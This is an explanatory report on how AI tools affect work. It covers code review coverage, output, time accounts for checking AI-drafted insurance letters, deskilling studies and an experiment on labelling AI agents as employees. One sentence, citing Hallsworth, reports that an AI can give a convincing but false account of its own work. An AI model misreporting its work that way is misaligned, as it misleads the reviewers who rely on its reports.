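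Developers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't show that the extra code was worth having, and AI tools may write more lines for the same job.

### What happened to review

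The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per human reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The number of pull requests also grew, which the percentages don't show. The company was handling 310 for every 100 it used to handle, and the table below applies the percentages to those counts.

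| | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed silently | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but there were also more reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and approved about twice as many without commenting. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Carelessness doesn't explain all of that growth, because the company had begun to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

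Time to approval can mislead managers about whether reviewers have caught up. In the same records, the slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours from start to finish at the peak in 2025, and the figure then fell. It fell because fewer changes received comments from a person. Among those that did, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

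AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

### What reversals show about quality

If weaker review had let through many more serious mistakes, developers should have had to undo a larger share of changes. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times, but all pull requests rose by 1.8 times, so the share that were reverts fell slightly. The researchers also looked for bug fixes by the same author in the same repository within a week of a merge. Such fixes were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-authored changes, but new features were also 4.8 points more common, which suggests that those developers were busier in general.

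These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they don't show that quality held up. Somebody has to notice a problem before reverting a change, and people were now reading less of the code. Developers may also repair a fault without undoing the original change, and a security hole or a tangled design can go unnoticed for years. Less reassuringly, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones.

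The company could learn more by having people review a random sample of the changes nobody had looked at. Other companies should expect smaller gains in output, because this firm is keen on AI and has unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories.

### Code written and software released

After a pull request is merged, more work remains before anyone uses the product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at several stages for over 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many current "non-users" may use AI privately. The table gives the paper's estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A *commit* is a saved bundle of related edits, and a *release* is a numbered version of the finished software.

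| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Agents that work alone on an assigned task | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | not estimated |
| All three together | about +1,630% | +180% | about +150% | +50% | +30% |

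News reports of this study give different figures because they cover different tools. MIT Sloan reports 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases for all three tools. Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines and 20% more releases, but only for the agents that work alongside a developer.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks, because AI speeds up writing but people still have to review, combine and release the results. In their highly simplified model, the *elasticity of substitution* between AI's output and later human work is 0.25, where 0 means that more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. They estimated this number from the autocomplete results alone.

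The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing. A count of releases also ignores their size, so a project that publishes a new version every month would show no gain however much each version improved. App stores provide a partial check. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, yet the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months didn't rise. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them.

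The company with the doubling target is measuring an intermediate step, so pull requests can double while the software that customers receive changes much less.

### A million reviews

One company's records might reflect circumstances peculiar to that company, but Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. They divided each project's history into a period before AI reviewers, one with AI that only commented on the code, and one with AI agents that could also look up context and run tools.

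Projects that took up AI reviewers gradually, or moved quickly to agents, needed fewer days per thousand lines to reach decisions in the last period. The figure fell from 8.5 to 6.0 in the first group and from 10.4 to 5.9 in the second. Projects that had relied heavily on the earlier AI reviewers saw no clear gain. These figures are hard to interpret because they depend on the number of lines. If AI makes code wordier, review will seem faster even if decisions take just as long. For example, a decision that takes one day counts as 10 days per thousand lines for a 100-line change, but only 5 for a 200-line change.

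To assess quality, Zhong and colleagues counted "review smells", warning signs that a program can find in the records. Examples are a change of more than 500 lines, a decision that takes over two days, and one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of pull requests that only people reviewed, and in 78% to 94% of those with AI involved.

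Most of that difference came from the rule about repeated reviewers, which was broken in 16% of human-only reviews and more than half of those involving AI. A project that uses one AI to review everything will break this rule automatically. A single reviewer may well miss the same kinds of bugs every time, but the count doesn't show that more bugs got through. The results are also only associations, and projects may use AI reviewers on different kinds of changes.

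### Who counts as a reviewer

Even a simple measure such as review coverage depends on definitions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covered only merged pull requests. It found that the share of agent-written ones without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. The paper also cites a study that found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers commenting less and approving more over time.

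The measured rate of independent review depends heavily on whether the person who asked the agent for the code and then looked it over counts as its reviewer or its author. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written changes had more independent review than human-written ones if that person counted as a reviewer, and less if they counted as the author. The claims office's coverage is likewise 98% if the handler who requested the draft counts as its reviewer, and close to zero if the office requires a second person.

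### Whether people must review every change

If reviewers can't keep up, a company can slow the writing of code, hire more reviewers, or stop requiring a person to look at everything. Monperrus (2026) argues for the last option in *The End of Code Review*. He says that a human reviewer who sees plausible code that passes its tests can't face the effort of a real examination and approves it, which delays the work and gives the appearance of assurance but little actual assurance. He proposes that a separate AI agent review routine changes, with people stepping in when its verdict is uncertain or the risk is high. Several different models can review the same change, he says in response to the objection that an AI may miss the same faults it tends to write.

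Some organisations already have opposing rules on whether people should review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code. Guidelines from the security group OWASP and from Debian, a free operating system, require a person to review every pull request, citing security and the need for human responsibility.

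The strongest evidence for Monperrus's side is that AI reviewers have become good at finding bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave them old pull requests that each contained a bug people had later confirmed. The best reviewer named the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of the open-source cases, up from 47.7% for a model five months older. It found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging.

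However, the same AI missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. The test left out bugs that nobody has found, and its main score didn't count false alarms. The results come from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers at a large software company directly, through 24 interviews and a survey with 2,590 responses. In the survey, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least that often. One interviewee said authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". Most respondents thought AI had improved the quality and speed of their reviewing, but those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up than those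 who didn't. Perhaps people with the longest queues are the most likely to use AI.

Many developers also want a person to answer for the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most had lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests, and respondents valued a clear statement of who owned the change. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 62.5% of respondents described checking AI-generated code more deeply, for example by running it themselves, because it can look clean and still be wrong. These are self-reports, and they contrast with the rise in silent approvals at the company with the doubling target.

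Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. The remaining disagreement is about routine changes, which the evidence supports having an AI review first. Whether a person should also review them depends on how many more bugs that person would find, which none of these studies measured. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-generated reviews helped expert developers find a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, so giving a human reviewer an AI's review doesn't guarantee a better check.

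### What a record can't show

An approval shows that someone pressed a button, but she may not have read the change. A missing record doesn't mean that nobody read it, since maintainers may inspect a pull request without leaving a comment, as Duma and colleagues point out. A handler who phones a customer to confirm a date before signing may leave the same record as one who signs after a glance.

A comment is only slightly better evidence than silence that a reviewer checked a change. Zhong and colleagues quote a reviewer who couldn't reproduce the bug but found the change "very reasonable", and the project then merged it. A count of human comments would include that one, and could also include comments that AI wrote. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 13% of those asked how they used AI for review said they had it generate comments, which they then posted by hand unchanged.

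Time on screen has the same weakness. A letter can be open behind another window, and a handler with two screens may study the file while the system records no activity in the draft. Tracking her mouse would add detail but wouldn't show whether she compared the two sums.

All of these measures become less reliable once people have a reason to improve them, a problem usually called *Goodhart's law*. If the claims office demanded a comment on every letter, silent approvals would vanish and "checked, fine" would appear 4,000 times. If it set a minimum of five minutes, handlers would leave letters open that long whether or not they were reading them. Bainbridge's operators were responding to a similar rule when they wrote down readings without noticing what they were.

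A target can also draw attention away from everything else, even when people meet it honestly. The software company doubled its pull requests, apparently without much trickery, but a change nobody had read counted toward its target as much as one a colleague had reviewed line by line.

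## Counting time, effort and skill across everyone involved

A count of approved letters measures only one stage of the work. To find out whether the tool saves time overall, the claims office needs a *time account*, which adds up the minutes everyone spends on a letter, including people who never use the tool. It covers the author who drafts the letter, the reviewer who checks it, the recipient who has to act on it, and whoever corrects the mistakes.

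Before the tool, the handler spent 20 minutes writing each letter. Now she spends 10 minutes reviewing the tool's draft and correcting the errors she finds. Suppose a letter that goes out wrong takes 180 minutes to put right, of which the complaints desk spends 100, the team leader 20, and the customer 60, mostly looking for papers and waiting on the phone. The average total time per letter is *t* + *w* × *R*, where *t* is the handler's time, *w* is the share of letters that go out wrong and *R* is the repair time for each wrong letter.

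| | Handler | Letters sent wrong | Repair, averaged over all letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 20 min | 3% | 5.4 min | 25.4 min |
| With the tool, 70% catch rate | 10 min | 1.5% | 2.7 min | 12.7 min |
| With the tool, 40% catch rate | 10 min | 3% | 5.4 min | 15.4 min |
| With the tool, a glance that catches nothing | 2 min | 5% | 9.0 min | 11.0 min |

When handlers catch 70% of errors, 400 letters take 5,080 minutes a day in total, the same as 200 letters took before the tool. The total is lowest, however, when handlers barely look at the drafts. A handler who only glances at them saves herself 8 minutes a letter compared with one who catches 70% of errors, but takes up 6.3 minutes of other people's time: 3.5 at the complaints desk, 2.1 for the customer and 0.7 for the team leader. If handlers only glanced at 400 letters a day, the complaints desk would need 2,000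 minutes for repairs, up from 600 before the tool, and its queue would grow unless someone moved staff there.

*AI Debt* makes the same point by comparing unchecked output to a loan that somebody else often has to repay. It therefore argues that organisations should measure the whole workflow, not just the time individual users save.

To complete the account, the office can follow a random sample of letters for a fixed period, with the complaints desk noting the letter's reference number on every call. Relying on complaints alone would make mistakes seem less serious than they are, because an underpayment that the customer never notices takes no repair time. In the ten days of records described earlier, about 60 wrong letters went out and the office corrected 16, at 180 minutes each, so repairs averaged 48 minutes per wrong letter. Using that average, glancing would appear to take 4.4 minutes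 a letter and proper checking 10.7.

The recipient's ordinary reading time counts too. If the tool's letters are wordier and take each customer two minutes longer to read, the total at a 70% catch rate rises from 12.7 minutes to 14.7.

### Adding the harm to claimants

The account favours glancing because it counts only minutes. It leaves out the customer who can't afford to mend her ceiling because the letter offered too little. To include her, the office can estimate the harm from an average wrong letter, *H*, in minutes of work that would be worth as much. The total becomes

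*t* + *w* × (*R* + *H*).

Catching 70% of errors is then better than glancing if *H* is more than about 49 minutes. If the handler catches only 40%, *H* must be more than 220 minutes, because the same ten minutes of work prevents less harm.

Suppose that, of every 100 wrong letters, 80 do no lasting harm, 15 do harm that the office values at 200 minutes each, and 5 do harm that it values at 3,000 minutes each. The average harm per wrong letter is 180 minutes, and the five worst letters account for 150 of those minutes. The total is now 15.4 minutes for a 70% catch rate, 20.0 for glancing and 20.8 for a 40% catch rate, compared with 30.8 for the old way of working.

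Putting a price on harm involves judgement, and the insurer has an interest in setting it low. A letter that offers £200 too little saves the insurer £200, but the insurer has to avoid counting that as income. An office that can't agree on a price can instead limit the share of letters that go out wrong, and choose the quickest way of working that stays within the limit. If the limit is 3%, the office can't rely on glancing, however much time it saves.

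### Work passed on to colleagues

Inside an organisation, the recipient is often the next colleague to handle the work. In September 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab gave the name *workslop* to AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. They had surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), 40% had come across workslop in the previous month and reported spending an average of 1 hour 56 minutes on each instance. Respondents thought it made up about 15% of the work they received.

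BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* uses respondents' salaries to convert this time into $186 a month for each affected employee. A company with 10,000 staff, 4,000 of them affected, would lose about $9 million a year ($186 × 12 × 4,000).

These numbers depend heavily on the survey question, quoted in *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025). It asked people about work that they believed was AI-generated and that "looks like it completes a task at work, but is actually unhelpful". Respondents had to guess whether AI had produced the work and then recall how long they had spent on it. Collins mainly objects that the survey had no counterfactual. Colleagues sent each other bad slides long before AI, and people who send careless AI work might have sent careless work anyway. The survey also didn't ask how much time good AI work had saved.

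BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* partly answers the first objection by reporting that each instance took about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp scientist, gave the journalist Katie Jacobs the same figure. If AI is responsible only for those 20 minutes, the $9 million cost shrinks to about $1.6 million. Even the 20-minute figure depends on respondents imagining what would have happened without AI. The BetterUp page also gives the sample as 1,004 people in one place and 1,150 in another.

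Estimates of how many people send workslop vary even more. Axios reports that 18% of AI users admitted sending AI content that was unhelpful, low in effort or low in quality. BetterUp reports that 53% of employees admitted that at least some of the work they send may be workslop. BetterUp's *Workslop* summarises later surveys, which brought the total number of workers surveyed to nearly 2,300 across the United States, Canada and Britain. Among Canadian desk workers, 44% had received workslop in the past month. Repeating the survey shows that people keep reporting the problem, but it doesn't make their estimates of time more accurate. BetterUp sells coaching that it presents as a remedy.

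Other surveys suggest that AI use does transfer work to other people, though how much is unknown. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI use that moved work to the recipient, who had to verify claims, cut through padding or redo the task. A few complained about colleagues who attached a note asking the reader to check the AI's output. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) covers 32,352 workers in 47 countries. Two-thirds of those who used AI at work had at some time relied on its output without evaluating it. More than a quarter of employees said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks, though many also reported gains in efficiency.

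Software companies also publish surveys of the hours people spend supervising AI, but these are weaker evidence still. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* cites a figure from the accounting software firm Sage of perhaps 15 or more hours a week. That is nearly two working days. It might be true of a few heavy users, but it can't describe a typical employee if only 16% of American employees use AI daily. A firm that sells software with built-in checks also has a reason to publish a large number.

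### The burden of verification

Measuring only the time spent on checking leaves out some of what it demands of people. In a November 2026 essay that the Kansas Press Association republished, Karen Feigh calls the full demand the *verification burden*. It includes the difficulty of knowing when to stop, the trouble of rechecking corrections, and a loss of motivation, because writing produces visible progress while an hour of checking may establish only that nothing was wrong.

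Feigh writes that the time and mental energy people spend on checking often offset AI's gains, and links the term to a paper for ICIS 2026, an international conference on information systems. She also cites research in which people who had found a mistake were less likely to fix it if the fix took more work. A handler under a quota may therefore notice an awkward paragraph, see that rewriting it would take 15 minutes, and send it unchanged. In a test that asked her only to point out the error, she would count as having caught it.

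*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) defines the burden as the workload, time, mental intensity and coordination that checking requires. It predicts that the burden will be lighter in software, where automatic tests do much of the checking. That may be true of a single change, but the number of pull requests per human reviewer still doubled at the company with the output target.

The time spent checking varies so much between tasks that an office shouldn't deduct a standard percentage for it from the time its AI tool saves. Checking a legal argument, for example, can take longer than writing it.

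### Felt time and measured time

A questionnaire may not give the claims office an accurate time account, because people can misjudge how long their work takes. The best-known evidence for this is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's first trial of this kind. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 real tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Dubach notes in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. So a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80.

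The slowdown occurred among people who knew their code very well and were using early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about current tools. The gap between how long people thought the work took and the measured time could easily have lasted longer, since it depends on people's judgement as well as on the software.

The experiment METR started in August 2025 suggested that AI sped developers up. Developers who had taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and the developers and tasks likely to gain most from AI were often missing from the experiment, as explained earlier. Time had also become harder to record, because some developers set an AI agent to work on one task and did something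 unrelated while they waited. Some also said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, so the times being compared weren't always for equivalent work.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis on an online forum, found speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the context. Its overall estimate was 20%, based on assumptions that deliberately favoured large gains to account for the tasks and developers missing from the experiment.

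Self-reports give far bigger numbers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. The survey also asked about *value*, meaning how much more useful work they produced, and the medians for three versions of that question were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building a dashboard that would have taken a week by hand, even though the project hardly needs one.

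METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured time, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public work that METR could check, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also lean towards enthusiasts.

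METR's newest study design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make a program that trains an AI model run faster, and randomly assigned them to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task. Comparing a newer model with an older one is right for an office deciding whether to pay for an upgrade, but it doesn't measure the gain from using AI over working without it.

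The claims office can measure for itself how far handlers' estimates of their time differ from the actual time. For a few randomly chosen letters each week, it can ask the handler how long the letter took and compare the answer with an observer's timing. If handlers guess seven minutes for letters that take ten, the account should use the observer's figure.

### Mental effort

Ten minutes of comparing sums may be more tiring than ten minutes of writing. In the experiment *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), people who used AI prepared better from a case file but found the work no less effortful than people without it. Those given a complete AI analysis at the start rated the effort highest, possibly because they had to read the analysis as well as the file. People who built an analysis with the AI by choosing which questions to pursue found the work less demanding.

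Accountability seems to add to the effort. A programmer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said that AI hadn't eased the mental load, because "I need to look through the result line by line". Hallsworth suggests in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that supervising gets harder once people discover that an AI can give a convincing but false account of its own work, because they no longer trust it but still can't see at once where it is wrong.

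The opposite worry is that people think too little. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 real examples from them. For every kind of thinking the survey covered, most respondents said AI had reduced the effort, though the majority was smallest for evaluating results. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Respondents also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers into their work.

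The survey didn't test how well respondents thought, so this result isn't evidence that AI damages thinking. It also can't separate neglect from cases where people reasonably trust the AI and think little about the task, such as asking for a polite version of a two-line email. *Is AI killing worker cognition?* (Moody, 2026) reports several surveys in which employees say that AI has worsened their critical thinking or judgement, and these have the same weaknesses.

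Thinking less at the start may also make later checking slower. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) suggests this may be why people who could hand over a writing task immediately needed more time to judge AI content afterwards. They may not have understood the task well enough to have anything to judge the content against. This explanation hasn't been tested, but the handler who never read the surveyor's report is in the same position.

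### Whether skills fade

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose skills they no longer practised. The most discussed recent test of this prediction is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study of four Polish centres by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The centres had introduced an AI that highlights suspicious growths on the screen during a bowel examination, and their doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after.

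The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were very experienced, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

The study was observational, however, and something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths even if they haven't lost any skill. The patients might also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, so a change in attention may be a better explanation, perhaps because doctors had grown used to waiting for the highlight. The result is the same for the patient, but a doctor can probably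 recover attention faster than skill.

People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers worked on two tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it, and those who had used the AI scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others. The AI users had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

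The gap between the two groups was largest on questions about debugging, or finding faults in code. Programmers without the AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them something. Within the AI group, people who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write everything. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

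Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study, but the sample was small, the quiz came straight after the tasks, and the experiment didn't follow anyone over months of work. A programmer who will always have the assistant may not need to remember every command, but she does need to recognise faulty code if she is checking it. AI also sometimes teaches people, as with the customer-support agents who kept working faster when their assistant was down.

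The two kinds of loss can combine in an office. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that expert reviewers who resign may be replaced by juniors who trust AI content more and sign it off faster. If those juniors have never written the letters themselves, it isn't clear where the next experts will come from.

### Testing staff without the tool

The office could test directly whether handlers are losing skill by having them write some letters by hand. Scoring each fact would give a finer measure than counting wrong letters, because at an error rate of 3% a hundred letters would contain only about three wrong ones. The office could prepare two sets of ten old claim files, matched for difficulty, with five things to get right in each, such as the sum, the clause, the deadline, the paragraph on appeals and a leak that began before the policy did.

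Each handler writes a set of ten letters without the tool, with 20 minutes per letter and her usual reference material. Five handlers take the first set now and the second in six months, and the other five do the reverse, so that a harder second set doesn't look like a loss of skill. The test should be separate from the daily queue so that it doesn't measure tiredness from the new target.

Each test of ten handlers produces 500 scored facts. If the share they get right falls from 95% to 90%, the plausible range for the fall is about 2 to 8 percentage points, as long as one or two people don't account for most of the fall. Two tests a year take 4,000 minutes. Spread over about 100,000 letters, that adds less than three seconds per letter to the time account.

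An office should run the first test before it introduces the tool, to get a baseline. If the tool is already in use, the office can still start testing now and watch for further change. The order of the mistakes is also informative. A handler who struggles with the first two letters but writes the next eight as well as she used to was only out of practice.

Asking handlers how the test felt would be a poor substitute. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an experiment with about 270 professionals. Those who had copied and pasted AI answers were 21% less satisfied with their results when they went back to writing without AI. A handler may therefore dislike her unaided letter even if it is as good as the ones she used to write.

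New trainees need a different comparison, since they have no earlier skill to lose. The office can randomly assign them to write letters by hand for their first month or to start with the tool, then give both groups the same files at the end. One office would need several years of trainees to get a clear answer, so insurers with many branches are better placed to try it.

Finally, the office should compare these scores with the share of planted errors that handlers catch. If handlers write worse letters by hand but still find as many of the tool's mistakes as before, the loss matters mainly when the tool is down. If both measures fall, handlers may be losing the knowledge they need to check the drafts.

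## Finding out who feels responsible and who is held responsible

A handler who knows enough to find the tool's mistakes may still not look for them if she thinks someone else is responsible for the letter. The office can learn what she thinks by asking her and by watching what she does when she can get a second opinion. To learn who is held responsible, it needs other evidence, mainly contracts, rulings and records of who paid for earlier mistakes.

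### Measuring perceived responsibility

One method is to give people 100 points to divide among everyone and everything that might be responsible for a piece of work. A handler who has just signed a letter might give herself 50 points, the team leader 15, the insurer's management 10 and the AI tool 25. This is more informative than asking whether she feels responsible, since almost everyone would say yes.

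The office can also ask several people how much of the responsibility for the same letter is theirs, out of 100 points, and add up their answers. If the handler takes 50, the team leader 10 and the manager who bought the tool 5, nobody has claimed the other 35.

The points have to add up to 100, but responsibility has no fixed total, since two people can each be fully answerable for the same mistake. A handler who gives the tool 25 points may mean only that it caused the error, and still think that catching the error was entirely her job.

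An office can look at what handlers do, as well as what they say, by recording when they ask for a second review. Nearly everyone will ask if there is no downside, so there has to be one. For example, the office could take away ten minutes of a handler's working time for each request unless the second reviewer finds a mistake. A handler who still asks may doubt her own check, or she may want another name on the letter. To tell which, the office has to know how many errors she missed, so the method works best on drafts with planted errors.

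The office can also ask a handler to rate her willingness to sign from 1 to 5, or let her decline to sign. It is useful to know if she would send a letter from "the Claims Department" but not under her own name.

### The "AI employee" experiment

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, used all three kinds of measure to study some employers' new practice of giving *AI agents* (programs that can carry out a series of steps on their own) a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. The researchers, from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart.

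About a week later the researchers invited the managers to take part in an experiment, which produced 813 usable responses. Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. Human resources managers all got the same job descriptions, and finance managers all got the same budgets, but the researchers randomly varied what the managers read about who had drafted them. Some read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the author was an employee reporting to them, either an AI called ALEX-3 or a human called Alex.

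The managers then divided 100 points of accountability, rated their confidence in signing off, and decided whether to ask for another reviewer. When asking was free, 98% of the AI-tool group asked for one. In the costly version, asking earned managers money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost them money if they had caught most. Fewer than half of the AI-tool group asked on those terms.

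Across all the managers, the "AI employee" label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The estimates in the table come from a March 2026 draft of the paper. They are changes, in points out of 100, under the "AI employee" label compared with the "AI tool" label.

| Outcome | Level with the "AI tool" label | Change, all managers | Change, firms without AI agents on a chart | Change, firms with AI agents on a chart |
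|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (F1) | 48 | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Asked for a costly second review | 46 | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Responsibility given to oneself | 59 | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Responsibility given to the AI | 14 | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

In firms that already listed AI agents, the accuracy score fell from 44 to 37. Requests for costly review rose from 50% to 72%. Managers assigned about 9 fewer points of responsibility to themselves and about 8 more to the AI. Their confidence in signing off did not measurably change.

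Across the whole sample, managers with the human Alex gave their team about 12 more points than managers with the AI tool did, presumably because Alex belonged to the team. Nearly all of those points came out of the share that managers with the tool gave the AI, so both groups kept about the same amount of responsibility for themselves.

In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explained the result by comparing AI with a spreadsheet. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet think of it as their own, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe that Steve had made it. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager whose organisation has an agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake. Wiles and her co-authors use the term *accountability wedge* for the gap that results when people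 assign responsibility to a system that no employer can discipline and no court can hold liable.

### How much the subgroup can show

These results come from a small number of people. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at firms that list AI agents, about 187 did, or roughly 60 per label. The label lowered the accuracy score by an estimated 8 points more in these firms than in the others, with a plausible range of about 1 to 16 points. For the responsibility managers assigned to themselves, the plausible range for the difference between the two groups of firms just includes zero.

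Heil summarises a later version of the paper in an article also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and notes that this was not the main subgroup comparison the researchers had registered in advance. That matters because dividing a sample in enough ways will eventually produce a group with an effect by chance. The researchers also divided the managers by industry, company size and their own use of AI, and found no similar pattern.

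The label each manager saw was random, but which firms put agents on their charts was not. Those firms were larger, and their managers tended to be more junior. So we can't tell from the experiment whether the chart made managers respond to the label.

The stories differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the documents themselves, with a tool they had only recently started using. ALEX-3, by contrast, had drafted the documents itself and had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more closely than an established one, whatever its label.

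The extra requests for review have more than one possible explanation. In Rogelberg's *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026), co-author Matthew Kropp describes them as "passing the buck". According to Heil, the later version of the paper adds that a request creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone. But the managers who asked more often had missed more errors, and the payment scheme rewarded people for asking when they had missed more than half. In the March draft, the "AI employee" label raised the share of managers in these firms whose decision on whether to request review matched their need for it by about 17 percentage points. Perhaps the managers who asked knew they had checked poorly. Nobody observed what a second reviewer would have found, so the effect on the finished documents is unknown.

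Much of the coverage leaves out the finding that the label had no detectable effect on average. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises the researchers' own article in Harvard Business Review, reports a sample of more than 1,200 managers and an 18% fall in the errors they identified, but doesn't mention a subgroup. Rogelberg's article in Fortune and O’Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026), first published by MIT Technology Review, also present the effect as if it applied to managers in general. Krass and HCAMag, however, report that the label hardly mattered for most managers. The size of the fall also varies between sources, with 16% in the March draft's accuracy score and 17% in the later version that Heil describes.

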